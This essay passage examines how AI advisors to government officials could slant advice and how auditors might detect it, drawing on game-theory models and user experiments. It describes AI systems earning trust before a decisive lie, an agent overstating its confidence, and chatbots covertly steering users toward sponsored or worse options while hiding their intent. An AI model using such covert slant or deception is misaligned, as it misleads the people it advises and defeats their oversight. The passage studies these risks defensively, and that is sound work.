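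A little selection can help the receiver, though. Farina and colleagues measure how informative the exchange is by the correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's answer. When senders can show three balls, theory predicts a correlation of 0.70 if they draw three, 0.85 if ten and 0.24 if fifty. A sender who draws ten balls from a red urn can almost always show a strong selection, so a weak one indicates that the urn is yellow. With fifty balls, a sender with a yellow urn rarely has to show a weak selection either, so the receiver learns less from a strong one.

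The students behaved much as the theory predicts. Senders who drew one ball showed it only 66% of the time, but those who drew ten or fifty and could show one always did. Receivers grew more sceptical when senders drew more balls, though not sceptical enough. Their mistakes were about as large for selected evidence as for concealed evidence, but selection did more damage overall because it was far more common. Some senders were more scrupulous than the theory assumes and held back their best balls when the urn was yellow.

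Compulsory disclosure, a common remedy for concealment, would change little here. Senders would have to show the full number of balls, which nearly all of them already did when they had plenty to choose from. A rule that every AI memo must cite at least six sources would fail for the same reason.

The receivers also knew how many balls the sender had drawn, an advantage that officials lack. Farina and colleagues prove for a simple case that their main predictions still hold when only the sender knows this number, but they did not test that case on people.

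### Fixing the reporting rule in advance

So far the advisor has chosen what to show after seeing the evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, studied an advisor who sets the reporting rule before seeing the evidence and tells the reader what it is. They found that such an advisor can sway a fully rational reader without hiding anything.

"Bayesian Persuasion" uses the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run, what to ask an expert) and must by law report the full result.

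Without an investigation the judge acquits everyone, because guilt is only 30% likely. A perfect investigation leads to 30 convictions. The prosecutor can do better with a worse investigation, one that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty but also does so for some share x of the innocent. When the result points to guilt, the judge's belief is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x)

which stays at 50% or more as long as x is no larger than 3/7. At exactly 3/7, the investigation points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge convicts all 60, knowing that half of them are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get this result. She acquits the other 40, who are all innocent. Her decision is right in 70 cases out of 100, which is what she would have achieved by acquitting everyone with no investigation at all. The prosecutor gets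 the whole benefit.

The battery official starts from a 50% chance that the subsidy works and will extend it only if that chance reaches 70%. A party that wants the subsidy extended does best if the advisor recommends extension whenever the subsidy works and in 3/7 of the cases where it doesn't. A favourable memo then raises the official's estimate to exactly 70%, so the official extends in 71% of cases, although only half of such subsidies work. The advisor is right every time it advises against extension, so an auditor who checked only its negative advice would find no errors.

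For an AI system, choosing an investigation could mean choosing what to measure. A system set up to count all the jobs at subsidised factories, rather than only those that would not exist without the subsidy, would produce accurate reports that make many failed subsidies look successful.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other way of communicating would benefit the advisor more, so 71% is a ceiling. That ceiling holds only if the official knows the rule. An official who mistakes the system for the honest advisor described earlier, whose favourable memos justify a belief of 80%, will extend after every favourable memo, however many the system sends.

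### Can an AI advisor commit itself?

Kamenica and Gentzkow defend their assumption with cases where an outside institution enforces the rule. The US Supreme Court requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Major medical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. Researchers disagree about whether anything comparable binds an AI system.

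Hasani Balyani and colleagues chose cheap talk for their tests of language models because, in their view, such models give advice after seeing the case and cannot bind themselves to a rule that outsiders can verify. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that the AI cannot commit. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite view in its model of rival developers. There, the developer commits by fixing an AI model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and releasing it. The AI model then follows one rule for turning cases into answers, even though it applies that rule after seeing each case.

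Collina and colleagues are right that a released model is a fixed rule, at least until the next update. But they also assume that the user knows the rule, and an official usually doesn't. Suppose a developer promises the 3/7 rule and secretly trains the model to recommend every extension. If the official cannot tell the difference, the developer gains by cheating, and an official who foresees this will ignore the advice. A rule the official cannot see therefore gives the developer little more power to persuade than no rule. The persuasion model fits better where the official can keep a system at one version and study how it behaves than where a deployer can rewrite the system prompt overnight.

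*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models an intermediate case. A central bank announces how it will report on the economy, but with some probability a political leader overrides it and chooses the message. The firm reading the report can't tell whether the leader intervened.

Suppose a deployer with an interest in the battery subsidy overrides the announced rule in 20% of cases, always to recommend extension. The announced rule can offset this by praising only 2/7 of the failing subsidies. The system as a whole then still praises 3/7 of them, and the official still extends in 71% of cases. But if the deployer overrides the rule more than 3/7 of the time (about 43%), a favourable memo no longer raises the official's belief to 70%, even if the rule itself never praises a failing subsidy. Extensions then drop from 71% of cases to none. A party that profits from moderate slant therefore has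 its own reason to want protection against tampering.

### The same facts in different words

All these models assume a reader who is indifferent to phrasing. Real people often react differently to "seven in ten factories met their job targets" than to "three in ten factories missed their job targets", even though the two statements contain the same information and a rational official would react to them identically.

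Cheng and colleagues use the term rhetorical misalignment for wording that leads people to worse decisions than the same information would support. In their study, 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience answered questions from the US medical licensing exam, read an analysis by one of eight language models, and could then revise their answers. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5% across 939 responses, but people switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 2.81% of cases on average across the models. That rate ranged from zero with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 6.6% with a small version of Llama.

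One participant had correctly judged that a patient with earwax and good hearing had no other problem, then changed their answer because the AI mentioned possible "undiagnosed hearing loss". A memo that said ending the subsidy "may put jobs at risk" could sway an official in the same way. More often, participants said they had deferred to the AI as an expert source, a reason they gave in 58.9% of the explanations the team could classify.

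Each model wrote its own analysis with its own facts and mistakes, so these results do not isolate the effect of wording. Participants who began with the right answer abandoned it 10.3% of the time when the model was wrong and 5.6% when it was right.

For a cleaner test, the team gave the models a common pool of facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an analysis of each question, and language models split it into single claims and reworded them neutrally. The readers were two versions of the model DeepSeek-V3.1 rather than people. One was prompted to reason by Bayes's rule and the other to show common human biases, such as giving too much weight to whatever it read first. If the two chose different answers after reading the same text, the team took it as a sign that the wording mattered.

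| Model that wrote the text | How often the two readers disagreed | Accuracy, Bayesian reader | Accuracy, biased reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 93.6% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.1% | 92.3% | 91.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.8% | 86.2% | 85.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.1% | 85.1% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.6% | 80.1% | 74.0% |

Wording made almost no difference with the stronger models, and newer models have since overtaken all of them. Even the gap for the small models is hard to interpret. If every text contained the same facts, the Bayesian reader should have done about equally well with all of them, but its accuracy fell from 93.6% with Gemini's text to 80.1% with Llama 3.1 8B's. The smaller models probably left out or garbled some facts. The simulated readers were also not very distinct. In a check with neutrally worded problems, an AI grader found signs of bias in 91%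 of the biased reader's answers and 87% of the Bayesian reader's.

None of the models was meant to mislead anyone, so the study measured clumsy wording rather than deliberate slant. A model instructed to favour one option might mislead readers much more effectively.

An office could borrow the team's method and have a second system restate a memo's claims in neutral language before an official reads them. This would not restore the missing evaluations, and it can remove real information. In one example, the original claim used the word "pathognomonic" for a combination of symptoms of the nerve disease ALS, meaning that the combination occurs in no other disease. The neutral version used the weaker word "characteristic".

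## Advisors whose motives are unknown, and what their record reveals

In most of the models so far, the official knows which way the advisor is slanted. An official reading the battery memo usually doesn't, and has to judge the AI system by its earlier advice. A year of accurate memos is a good reason to trust the next one only if a slanted system would probably have written something different during that year.

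### Truthful until it matters

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies a decision maker who does not know whether an advisor is a friend or an enemy. An enemy can become credible by supplying accurate and valuable information for a while, then use up that credibility on one false report.

Suppose the ministry must decide how much to spend on two schemes, a pilot for battery factories this year and a national programme next year. Each scheme is equally likely to work or fail, and the advisor knows which it will do. The official funds each scheme in proportion to the official's estimate of the chance that it works, so a 70% chance gets 70% of the full budget. The right share is 100% for a scheme that works and zero for one that fails. The official's loss is the square of the gap between the share given and the right share, and it counts five times as much for the national programme.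 The official thinks there is an 80% chance that the advisor is honest and a 20% chance that it is hostile, in which case it tries to make the official's losses as large as possible.

A hostile advisor that lies about the pilot causes a loss of 1, the maximum, because the official expects the truth at this stage. But the pilot's results expose the lie. The official then ignores the advisor and funds half of the national programme, which adds a loss of 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, for a total of 2.25.

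If the advisor instead tells the truth about the pilot, it causes no loss this year. Next year it lies, and the official funds 80% of a programme that fails or only 20% of one that works. Either error causes a loss of 5 × 0.64 = 3.2, so the hostile advisor does better by waiting. Waiting is the better strategy whenever the second decision matters at least 2.6 times as much as the first. If the two mattered equally, the hostile advisor would lie about the pilot about 83% of the time.

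An honest advisor and a hostile one would both have told the truth in the pilot, so the clean record contains no information about motive and the official's trust stays at 80%. The official is still right to listen, because the expected loss on the national programme, averaged over honest and hostile advisors, is 0.8 with advice and 1.25 without it.

People do sometimes tell the truth to earn trust for a later lie. During the Second World War, German intelligence took control of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, and kept sending Moscow accurate reports, apparently to keep its trust until a false report would matter. *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021) tested this tactic in a twenty-round laboratory game. In the main variant, the fifth round counted five times as much as any other, and one sender in five was a computer that always told the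 truth. The human senders earned more the further the receiver was from the truth. In theory, about 14% of them should have told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth. Across several variants, roughly 25% did, and they earned more than senders who used other strategies. Most receivers who had not yet seen a lie were not cautious in the fifth round.

Ettinger and Jehiel explain this by supposing that three-quarters of the players reason coarsely. A coarse receiver knows how often human senders lie on average, assumes the rate is the same in every round, and so takes four true messages as strong evidence of honesty.

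A ministry that tests an AI system on small tasks before using it for large ones could make the same mistake. This could happen even if the model plans nothing, because a deployer could leave the system prompt neutral during the trial and change it before the decision on the national programme. The ministry would then be relying on a record of how the system behaved under a different prompt.

### Noise as cover

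In the two-decision example, one lie ends the advisor's credibility, because an honest advisor who knows the truth is never wrong. But real advisors make mistakes. In *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets*, Benabou and Laroque extended Sobel's model to insiders and market gurus whose information is unreliable. They found that these people can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out, because each false announcement might have been an honest error.

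Suppose an honest advisor is right about subsidies 75% of the time. A hostile advisor has the same information but reverses its recommendation in one case out of five, which makes it right 65% of the time. If an official starts out 80% confident that the advisor is honest, one wrong recommendation lowers that confidence only to 74%. To tell the two advisors apart with reasonable confidence, the official would need about 156 cases with known results. A hostile advisor that saved its reversals for the most expensive cases would do more damage with the same record.

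An advisor can also overstate how sure it is. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI agent that tells a user how confident it is that it can do a task. The user then either pays the agent a fee to do the task or does it herself. The agent earns the fee whether or not it succeeds, and the user doesn't know how honest or capable the agent is.

Honest reporting provably cannot be an equilibrium. A user who expected honesty would blame a failure after a confident report on bad luck, which honest agents also have. The agent could then claim high confidence on a hard task without damaging its reputation for honesty.

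The team put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task, so that it could not misjudge its own ability. It still claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. By the team's calculation, such reports eliminate 68% of the gains that the user could have had from delegating. A user who understands the agent's incentives can recover some of this loss by discounting the reports, but 71% of it is unrecoverable because the reports no longer contain the necessary information. A supplier that charges a ministry for each use of its system has a similar incentive to make the system sound sure.

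### Honest advisors who avoid looking slanted

Suspicion can also distort honest advice. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) starts with a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor policy. If she says so, the policy maker will think she is more likely to be racist and will discount her advice on other questions. She may therefore recommend a policy she believes is bad, only to keep the policy maker listening to her.

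His model also has two decisions. The advisor is right with a known probability, and the decision maker learns the truth after each decision. A good advisor wants what the decision maker wants. A bad one always wants the same thing, such as more subsidies. Let the advisor's information be right 75% of the time, let the official's trust start at 80%, and let a bad advisor recommend every subsidy. Bayes's rule then gives:

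| Advice | Result | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the subsidy | It works | 75% |
| Extend the subsidy | It fails | 50% |
| Do not extend | Either | 100% |

A good advisor who recommends the subsidy loses some trust even when the subsidy works. Morris proves that this happens in every equilibrium where the advice conveys any information. A good advisor therefore has some reason to recommend against the subsidy, whatever the evidence.

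With these numbers the temptation is weak, because a good advisor whose evidence favours the subsidy gains by hiding that evidence only if the second decision matters at least 34 times as much as the first. But Morris also proves that if the second decision matters enough, the first piece of advice conveys no information. An advisor with many decisions ahead has more reputation to protect but also more time to earn it honestly, and Morris finds that a longer relationship can strengthen or weaken the temptation.

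In this model, watching an advisor's record also helps the official learn which kind of advisor this is, and sometimes restrains a bad one. Morris shows that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the damage to honest advice. The damage also depends on the official suspecting slant in one particular direction. If the official instead fears an enemy of the kind Sobel describes, who wants the wrong decision whatever it is, telling the truth doesn't hurt an advisor's reputation. The problem also doesn't arise if the advisor can prove afterwards what evidence it had.

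AI developers may face the same temptation. A developer with a client in the battery industry might fear accusations of favouritism and train its model to be less favourable to battery subsidies than the evidence justifies. An auditor looking for bias toward the industry would find none, but officials using the model would still get slanted advice.

### Asking the advisor to declare its bias

An official might ask how biased the advisor is. *Communicating Bias* (Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar, 2024) adds this question to Crawford and Sobel's model. The expert knows whether her bias is small or large, and declares it before learning the state of the world.

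In the battery budget example, suppose the bias is either €4 million or €12 million. An expert who admits to the larger bias can convey only two intervals and has an expected loss of 0.050. If she claims the smaller one, the official will distinguish four intervals, and her loss falls to 0.023. The official could make this lie less attractive by distinguishing fewer intervals when an expert declares a small bias, but lying would still reduce her loss with three intervals or with two. If the official ignores experts who declare a small bias, an expert who has one does better by claiming the large bias.

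Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Setting aside random strategies, a single expert's declarations are fully truthful only if the official ignores all later advice, whatever the expert declares. Truthful declarations become possible when two experts compete for the job.

If an official asks a chatbot whether it is biased about batteries, the answer is one more claim the official can't directly verify. If the bias is unintended, the model might not even be able to describe it.

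### When a longer record does not help

More messages do not always resolve a reader's uncertainty. In *Bayesian Doublespeak*, Cheng and Hsiaw (2023) consider a reader who receives an endless series of messages about one fixed question and does not learn the answer before acting.

Suppose an official wants to know whether battery subsidies work in general and receives a series of memos, each based on a new piece of evidence that points the right way 75% of the time. An honest advisor will write favourable memos 75% of the time if subsidies work and 25% of the time if they don't. A slanted advisor could ignore the evidence and make 75% of its memos favourable at random. Its record would be identical to that of an honest advisor if subsidies work.

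An official who starts with 80% trust in the advisor and a 50% belief in subsidies ends up 83% sure that they work, and even a thousandth memo would not change that figure. The slanted advisor achieves this by including enough unfavourable memos, since praising every subsidy would reveal its slant. Cheng and Hsiaw also describe an enemy that reverses every message, which confuses readers similarly. They find that an advisor's concern for its reputation can limit these tactics but can also make its messages worthless.

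The random advisor can go undetected only until someone can check its individual memos against what happened. That check would show that the subsidies it praised did no better than those it criticised.

### Limiting what the advisor can influence

An official who cannot find out whether an AI system is on their side can still limit the damage it could do. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) ask how much information to give an AI that may be either fully aligned with the user or fully opposed.

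Their example is a hospital choosing whom to treat. It gains 1 for each patient who needs the treatment and gets it, loses 1 for each patient treated unnecessarily, and gets 0 for everyone else. The hospital knows from past data what share of patients need treatment. It chooses another patient attribute, whose relationship to need it doesn't know, and asks the AI to report that relationship. The AI's report must agree with the past data, because the hospital would notice a contradiction.

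This check is weaker than it sounds. Suppose 40% of patients need treatment and the attribute divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients in need, the AI reports this, and the hospital gains 0.4 per patient. A hostile AI could instead report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report agrees with the data. The hospital then treats the 60% who don't need it and loses 0.6 per patient.

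The hospital can protect itself by choosing an attribute that singles out only a few patients. If 25% need treatment and the attribute singles out 1%, a hostile AI can cause at most that 1% to receive unnecessary treatment. It cannot get the other 99% treated, because it would have to report that at least half of them need treatment, which the data rule out. But the same choice also means that a friendly AI can help only 1% of patients.

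When less than a third of patients need treatment, enlarging the group improves the best case and worsens the worst case by the same amount. A hospital that weights the two cases by their probability should therefore give the AI nothing if it is more likely hostile than friendly. Otherwise the attribute should single out as many patients as need treatment. When need is closer to even, a hostile AI has more room to lie, and a compromise becomes worthwhile. With 40% in need, the best choice is:

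| Chance that the AI is hostile | Share of patients to single out |
|---|---|
| Below one-third | 40% |
| One-third to one-half | Just under 20% |
| Above one-half | None |

Fudenberg and Liang also let the hospital choose how strongly the attribute can predict need. If at most a third of patients need treatment and the hospital is moderately worried that the AI is hostile, the hospital should use an attribute that picks out a small group who certainly need treatment and lumps everyone else together. With 30% in need and even odds that the AI is hostile, this group would be about 16% of patients.

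A ministry could apply the idea by letting an AI system nominate a few factories for extra support while leaving the rest of the programme alone. It would be harder to apply to a single yes-or-no decision on the whole subsidy, where the system can influence everything or nothing. The model also assumes that the AI is either a perfect friend or a perfect enemy. A system that slightly slants many decisions is neither, and treating it as an enemy would waste much of its usefulness. The hospital also decides only once, so it cannot learn from earlier advice.

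### How many cases an audit needs

Where results do arrive, an auditor can look for slant statistically by comparing each piece of advice with the answer that turned out to be right. Suppose the differences have a mean of d, the slant, and a standard deviation of s, the noise. The average difference over n independent cases then has a standard error of s/√n.

At the usual 5% level, the auditor reports a slant when the average is more than 1.96 × s/√n from zero. To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true slant must exceed it by another 0.84 × s/√n. Adding the two gives d = 2.8 × s/√n, and therefore

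n = 7.84 × s²/d²

Halving the slant quadruples the number of cases. If the slant affects only a tenth of the cases and the auditor doesn't know which, the average slant is d/10, and the number rises about a hundredfold:

| Slant where it occurs | Cases needed if all are slanted | Cases needed if an unidentified tenth are slanted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5s | 31 | 3,100 |
| 0.2s | 196 | 19,600 |
| 0.1s | 784 | 78,400 |

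The €4 million exaggeration discussed earlier, with noise of €20 million, is a slant of 0.2s. An auditor with the 100 cases mentioned there would still miss it half the time. A ministry that made twenty comparable subsidy decisions a year would need almost ten years to collect 196 cases. Few AI systems last that long, and each new model or system prompt starts a new record. Slant is easier to detect in routine work, such as asylum decisions, where one system may handle thousands of cases.

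Conditional slant takes far fewer cases to find when the auditor has a specific suspicion. If the auditor suspects battery subsidies and these make up a tenth of the cases, 196 battery cases are enough, or 1,960 cases in all. An auditor with ten suspect topics has to set a stricter threshold for each, because ten tests give ten chances of a false alarm. With the usual correction, detecting a slant of 0.2s takes about 333 cases per topic, or 3,330 in total, which is still far below 19,600. But a list of suspects helps only if it includes the real trigger, which might be the reader's department or the amount of money involved rather than the topic.

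### Results that nobody sees

All these numbers assume that the auditor eventually learns the right answer. For the battery subsidy, that means knowing how many factories would have opened without the money, which nobody can observe directly. An evaluation can estimate this number, but evaluations are biased too. If the evaluators favor the subsidy as much as the AI system does, the differences between their estimates and the system's will average zero, and the auditor won't detect the slant, however many cases there are.

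Advice can prevent the results that would show whether it was right. In Arghal and colleagues' model, the user sees whether the agent succeeds at a task only if she delegates it. An agent that expects to fail can therefore protect its record by reporting low confidence so that she doesn't delegate. Similarly, a ministry that follows advice to end a subsidy may never find out whether the subsidy would have worked. An advisor slanted against subsidies would then leave fewer visible mistakes than one slanted toward them, whose failed programmes an auditor could count.

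Many questions ministers face have no right answer that later events could confirm. Whether 2,000 jobs are worth €100 million, for example, depends partly on how much the government values jobs. An auditor can still run a paired test, because it doesn't require knowing outcomes. The auditor gives the AI system two versions of a case that differ only in a detail that should not matter, and compares the advice.

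### Quotas

An auditor who cannot check individual recommendations might still check how often each kind appears. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) proposes a rule that requires each party's reports, over many independent decisions, to match the frequencies everyone expected in advance. The paper shows that as the number of decisions grows, the outcome approaches what honest reports would have achieved. The theory is about people reporting their own preferences, but a ministry could use the same rule for advice.

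If half of all subsidies deserve to continue, the ministry could tell an advisor to recommend exactly ten out of every twenty. An advisor that wants more subsidies, but also prefers good ones to bad ones, then does best to name the ten strongest, which is what the official wants to know.

The quota forces an honest advisor to make some errors, because the number of deserving subsidies varies between batches. The advisor gets an average of 1.8 recommendations wrong in a batch of 20 (9%) and about 18 in a batch of 2,000 (0.9%), which is why the result depends on having many decisions.

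A quota is poor protection against conditional slant. An advisor slanted only toward batteries can recommend every battery subsidy and keep the total at ten by rejecting a few deserving subsidies for other industries. The ministry would need a separate quota for batteries, and with only two or three battery decisions a year, that quota would cause more errors than it prevented. The ministry would also need to know in advance how many subsidies deserve to continue, the same benchmark that an auditor of the twenty memos lacked.

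### Calibration tests

An advisor that states probabilities is easier to audit, because the auditor can check whether it is calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if the events it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. If only half of the subsidies that a system rates 70% likely to work do work, the auditor has found a tilt, or at least a systematic error.

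Passing the test proves much less, because a slanted advisor can pass it too. The prosecutor-like advisor described earlier, whose rule gets as many subsidies extended as possible, would be perfectly calibrated if it gave a 70% probability with each favourable memo and zero with each unfavourable one.

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can still pass a calibration test in the long run, whatever happens. The forecaster uses its own record to choose each new forecast partly at random, in a way that evens out past discrepancies. Sandroni (2003), in *The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts*, showed that stricter tests can also be passed without knowledge. If a test on a fixed number of cases almost always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, an ignorant forecaster can find a randomized strategy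 that is very likely to pass it too.

Comparing two forecasters works better than testing one alone. In *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008), Al-Najjar and Weinstein showed that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a test can identify the informed one unless their forecasts are nearly the same. The test works because each result is evidence for whichever forecaster gave it the higher probability. Suppose one system gives every subsidy either an 80% or a 20% chance of success, while another always gives 50%. A calibration test might pass both. But if the first system's forecasts are on the right side of 50% in 16 of 20 cases, the results are 47 times as likely under its forecasts as under the other's.

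The comparison shows which system is better informed, but that system could still give slanted figures on the few questions that matter to its supplier.

### Budget forecasts

Governments' own budget forecasts are an example of a usable record. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts in 33 countries with the outcomes. On average, budget balances were worse than forecast by about 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead.

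This record was unusually easy to audit because the agencies forecast the same quantity every year and the outcome was later reported in the same units. If a typical three-year forecast missed by 3% of GDP (an illustrative figure), a slant of 1.5% would be half the typical miss, or 0.5s, and would take about 31 independent forecasts to detect. One country producing one forecast a year would need about three decades. Pooling countries shortens the wait, but by less than the number of countries suggests, because a recession throws off many countries' forecasts at once. The one-year tilt is much harder to detect and would take 784 forecasts if the typical miss were 2% of GDP.

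Frankel found that government forecasts were more optimistic during booms and in euro countries subject to the EU's deficit rules. Governments in those countries had a particular reason to forecast small deficits, because doing so let them appear to comply without cutting spending. An average error in one direction could still be honest optimism, but this pattern makes slant a better explanation than ordinary error. The pattern is also part of the case for independent forecasting offices.

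Some AI advice could leave a similar record. If the battery memo had to include a forecast of jobs at the subsidised factories in three years, an auditor could later compare it with the actual number, and do the same for every other subsidy. This would catch inflated job forecasts, but not a memo that included an accurate forecast and left out the evidence that most of those jobs would have existed without the subsidy.

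## Whether people notice slanted AI advice

The audits described so far need many cases and often years of results. An official who must decide within days has neither, and has to judge the advice by reading it. Several recent experiments tested how well people do this. Researchers secretly had an AI advisor favour one side, then recorded whether people followed its advice and whether they noticed the slant. Someone can notice the slant and still follow the advice, or reject the advice without suspecting anything.

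### Analysts who followed a coin flip

In October 2026, Anthropic, which develops Claude, published the experiment closest to a ministry's work. For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what a policy or treatment changed. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), each spent about an hour evaluating an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code. They then recommended that the cooperative either expand or end the programme.

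On the way to that recommendation they faced four choices, each with two defensible options, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences between farms | Compare changes over time |
| Which farms to cover | The full membership | Only enrolled farms |
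| How to weight farms | Each farm equally | By production |

For each participant, coin flips decided which option the agent would favour on each choice and on the final recommendation. The agent received these preferences in a system prompt that the participant could not see. Nobody told the agent to deceive anyone, and the same prompt included instructions to stay honest, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted a preference.

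Across the four choices, participants picked the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Even participants who had already taken a side switched in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed with them.

No participant guessed that the agent's positions had been set in advance. Participants who followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% of participants repeated one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, so poor memory doesn't explain why so few mentioned the agent. Just over half rated their recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

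The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the options it favored in the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. This is probably because the four choices shaped the estimate on which participants based their recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, and with only 50 people, the 82% is a rough figure.

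Because the leans were random, they often shifted an analysis in different directions. A party that wanted the battery subsidy extended would make them all favor extension. Suppose four such choices each raise or lower the subsidy's estimated benefit by €5 million. If analysts settle them by coin flip, the average effect is zero. If an agent always favors the higher estimate and analysts follow it 86% of the time, each choice adds €3.6 million on average, and the four together add €14.4 million. A reviewer who checked each choice separately would find nothing wrong.

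Following the agent was not necessarily a mistake, because an analyst choosing between two sound options loses little by taking the one that comes with an argument. The trial also cannot distinguish participants who were persuaded from those who just went along. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent does the calculations while the expert makes the important decisions, but in this trial the agent mostly made those decisions too.

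The team wrote that the agent's influence came from "making the case for only one option". It rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. On 77% of the choices, the agent stated its position before the participant had taken one, and on 39%, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

The trial has several weaknesses. The team registered its analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The trial used one task with synthetic data, and the participants knew the methods but not the subject. Nearly a third of them had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. The agent was also explicitly told to take sides, although an agent without such instructions has leanings too. In a separate check, it made the same five choices in 91% of runs.

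### Hiding the slant weakens it

Anthropic's agent argued its case openly, whereas Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what happens when a model also tries to hide that it is persuading. Their 2,012 participants, all frequent readers of e-books, each chose a book from a real Kindle catalogue. The researchers randomly marked one book in five as sponsored, so people choosing without influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

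| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

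The researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had promoted. They measured accuracy as the share of named books that were sponsored, and gave a zero to anyone who noticed no bias. Most failures came from participants who noticed no bias. Only 22.3% of those who used the persuasive chatbot reported any, but about 80% of the books named by those who did were sponsored.

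The persuasive chatbot raised the choice of sponsored books 41 points above chance, and the one that hid its intent raised it only 21 points. Hiding the intent roughly halved both the chatbot's influence and how often people detected it. The models may have promoted the books less forcefully when they had to look impartial. A company with an interest in battery subsidies could face the same trade-off between influence and detection if its model argued for them in conversation. It might avoid the trade-off with a memo that omits two evaluations, because leaving out the evidence against a subsidy makes the case for it look stronger.

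The stakes were low, and participants had little reason to be vigilant, because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random and those books were no worse than the others on average. Participants could exchange their book for one dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as anyone else. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, but most people who had wanted their book still wanted it.

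### Bad advice that people call helpful

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave their AI advisors an aim that was bad for the user. PNAS published the final version in September 2026 as *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice*. Each of the 233 participants faced three hypothetical decisions, either about money, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or about emotions, such as how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had four options, one of which the researchers designed to be the best.

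Participants rated the options, talked to an AI advisor for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The advisors had the user's personality profile. One advisor was neutral, and another had a hidden objective. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes this objective as a score of 100 points for steering the user to one particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad options, and nothing for the best one. A third advisor had the same objective plus a list of psychological tactics.

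In the financial decisions, participants shifted to a worse option 61.4% of the time with the hidden objective and 59.6% with the added tactics, compared with 28.3% with the neutral advisor. The abstract of the 2025 version gives 35.8% for the neutral advisor, which would make the effect smaller, though still large. In the emotional decisions, the rates were 42.3% with the hidden objective, 41.5% with the added tactics and 12.8% with the neutral advisor. The added tactics did not clearly raise either rate, so a deployer with a hidden aim may not need expertise in persuasion.

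In the financial decisions, 86.8% of people called the advisor with the hidden objective helpful, and 78.9% said so of the one with tactics, compared with 97.5% for the neutral advisor. A supplier could truthfully tell a ministry that nearly nine in ten users found its slanted system helpful. The ministry would learn something from that figure only if it knew how the same users rated a neutral system.

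Some participants became suspicious. The researchers never asked about ulterior motives, but 13.2% of those who discussed financial decisions with the hidden-objective advisor mentioned signs of them, as did 28.9% when the advisor used tactics. Nobody mentioned such signs in the neutral advisor. The groups had only about 40 people each, so the difference between 13% and 29% is six people. More participants may have had doubts they didn't write down.

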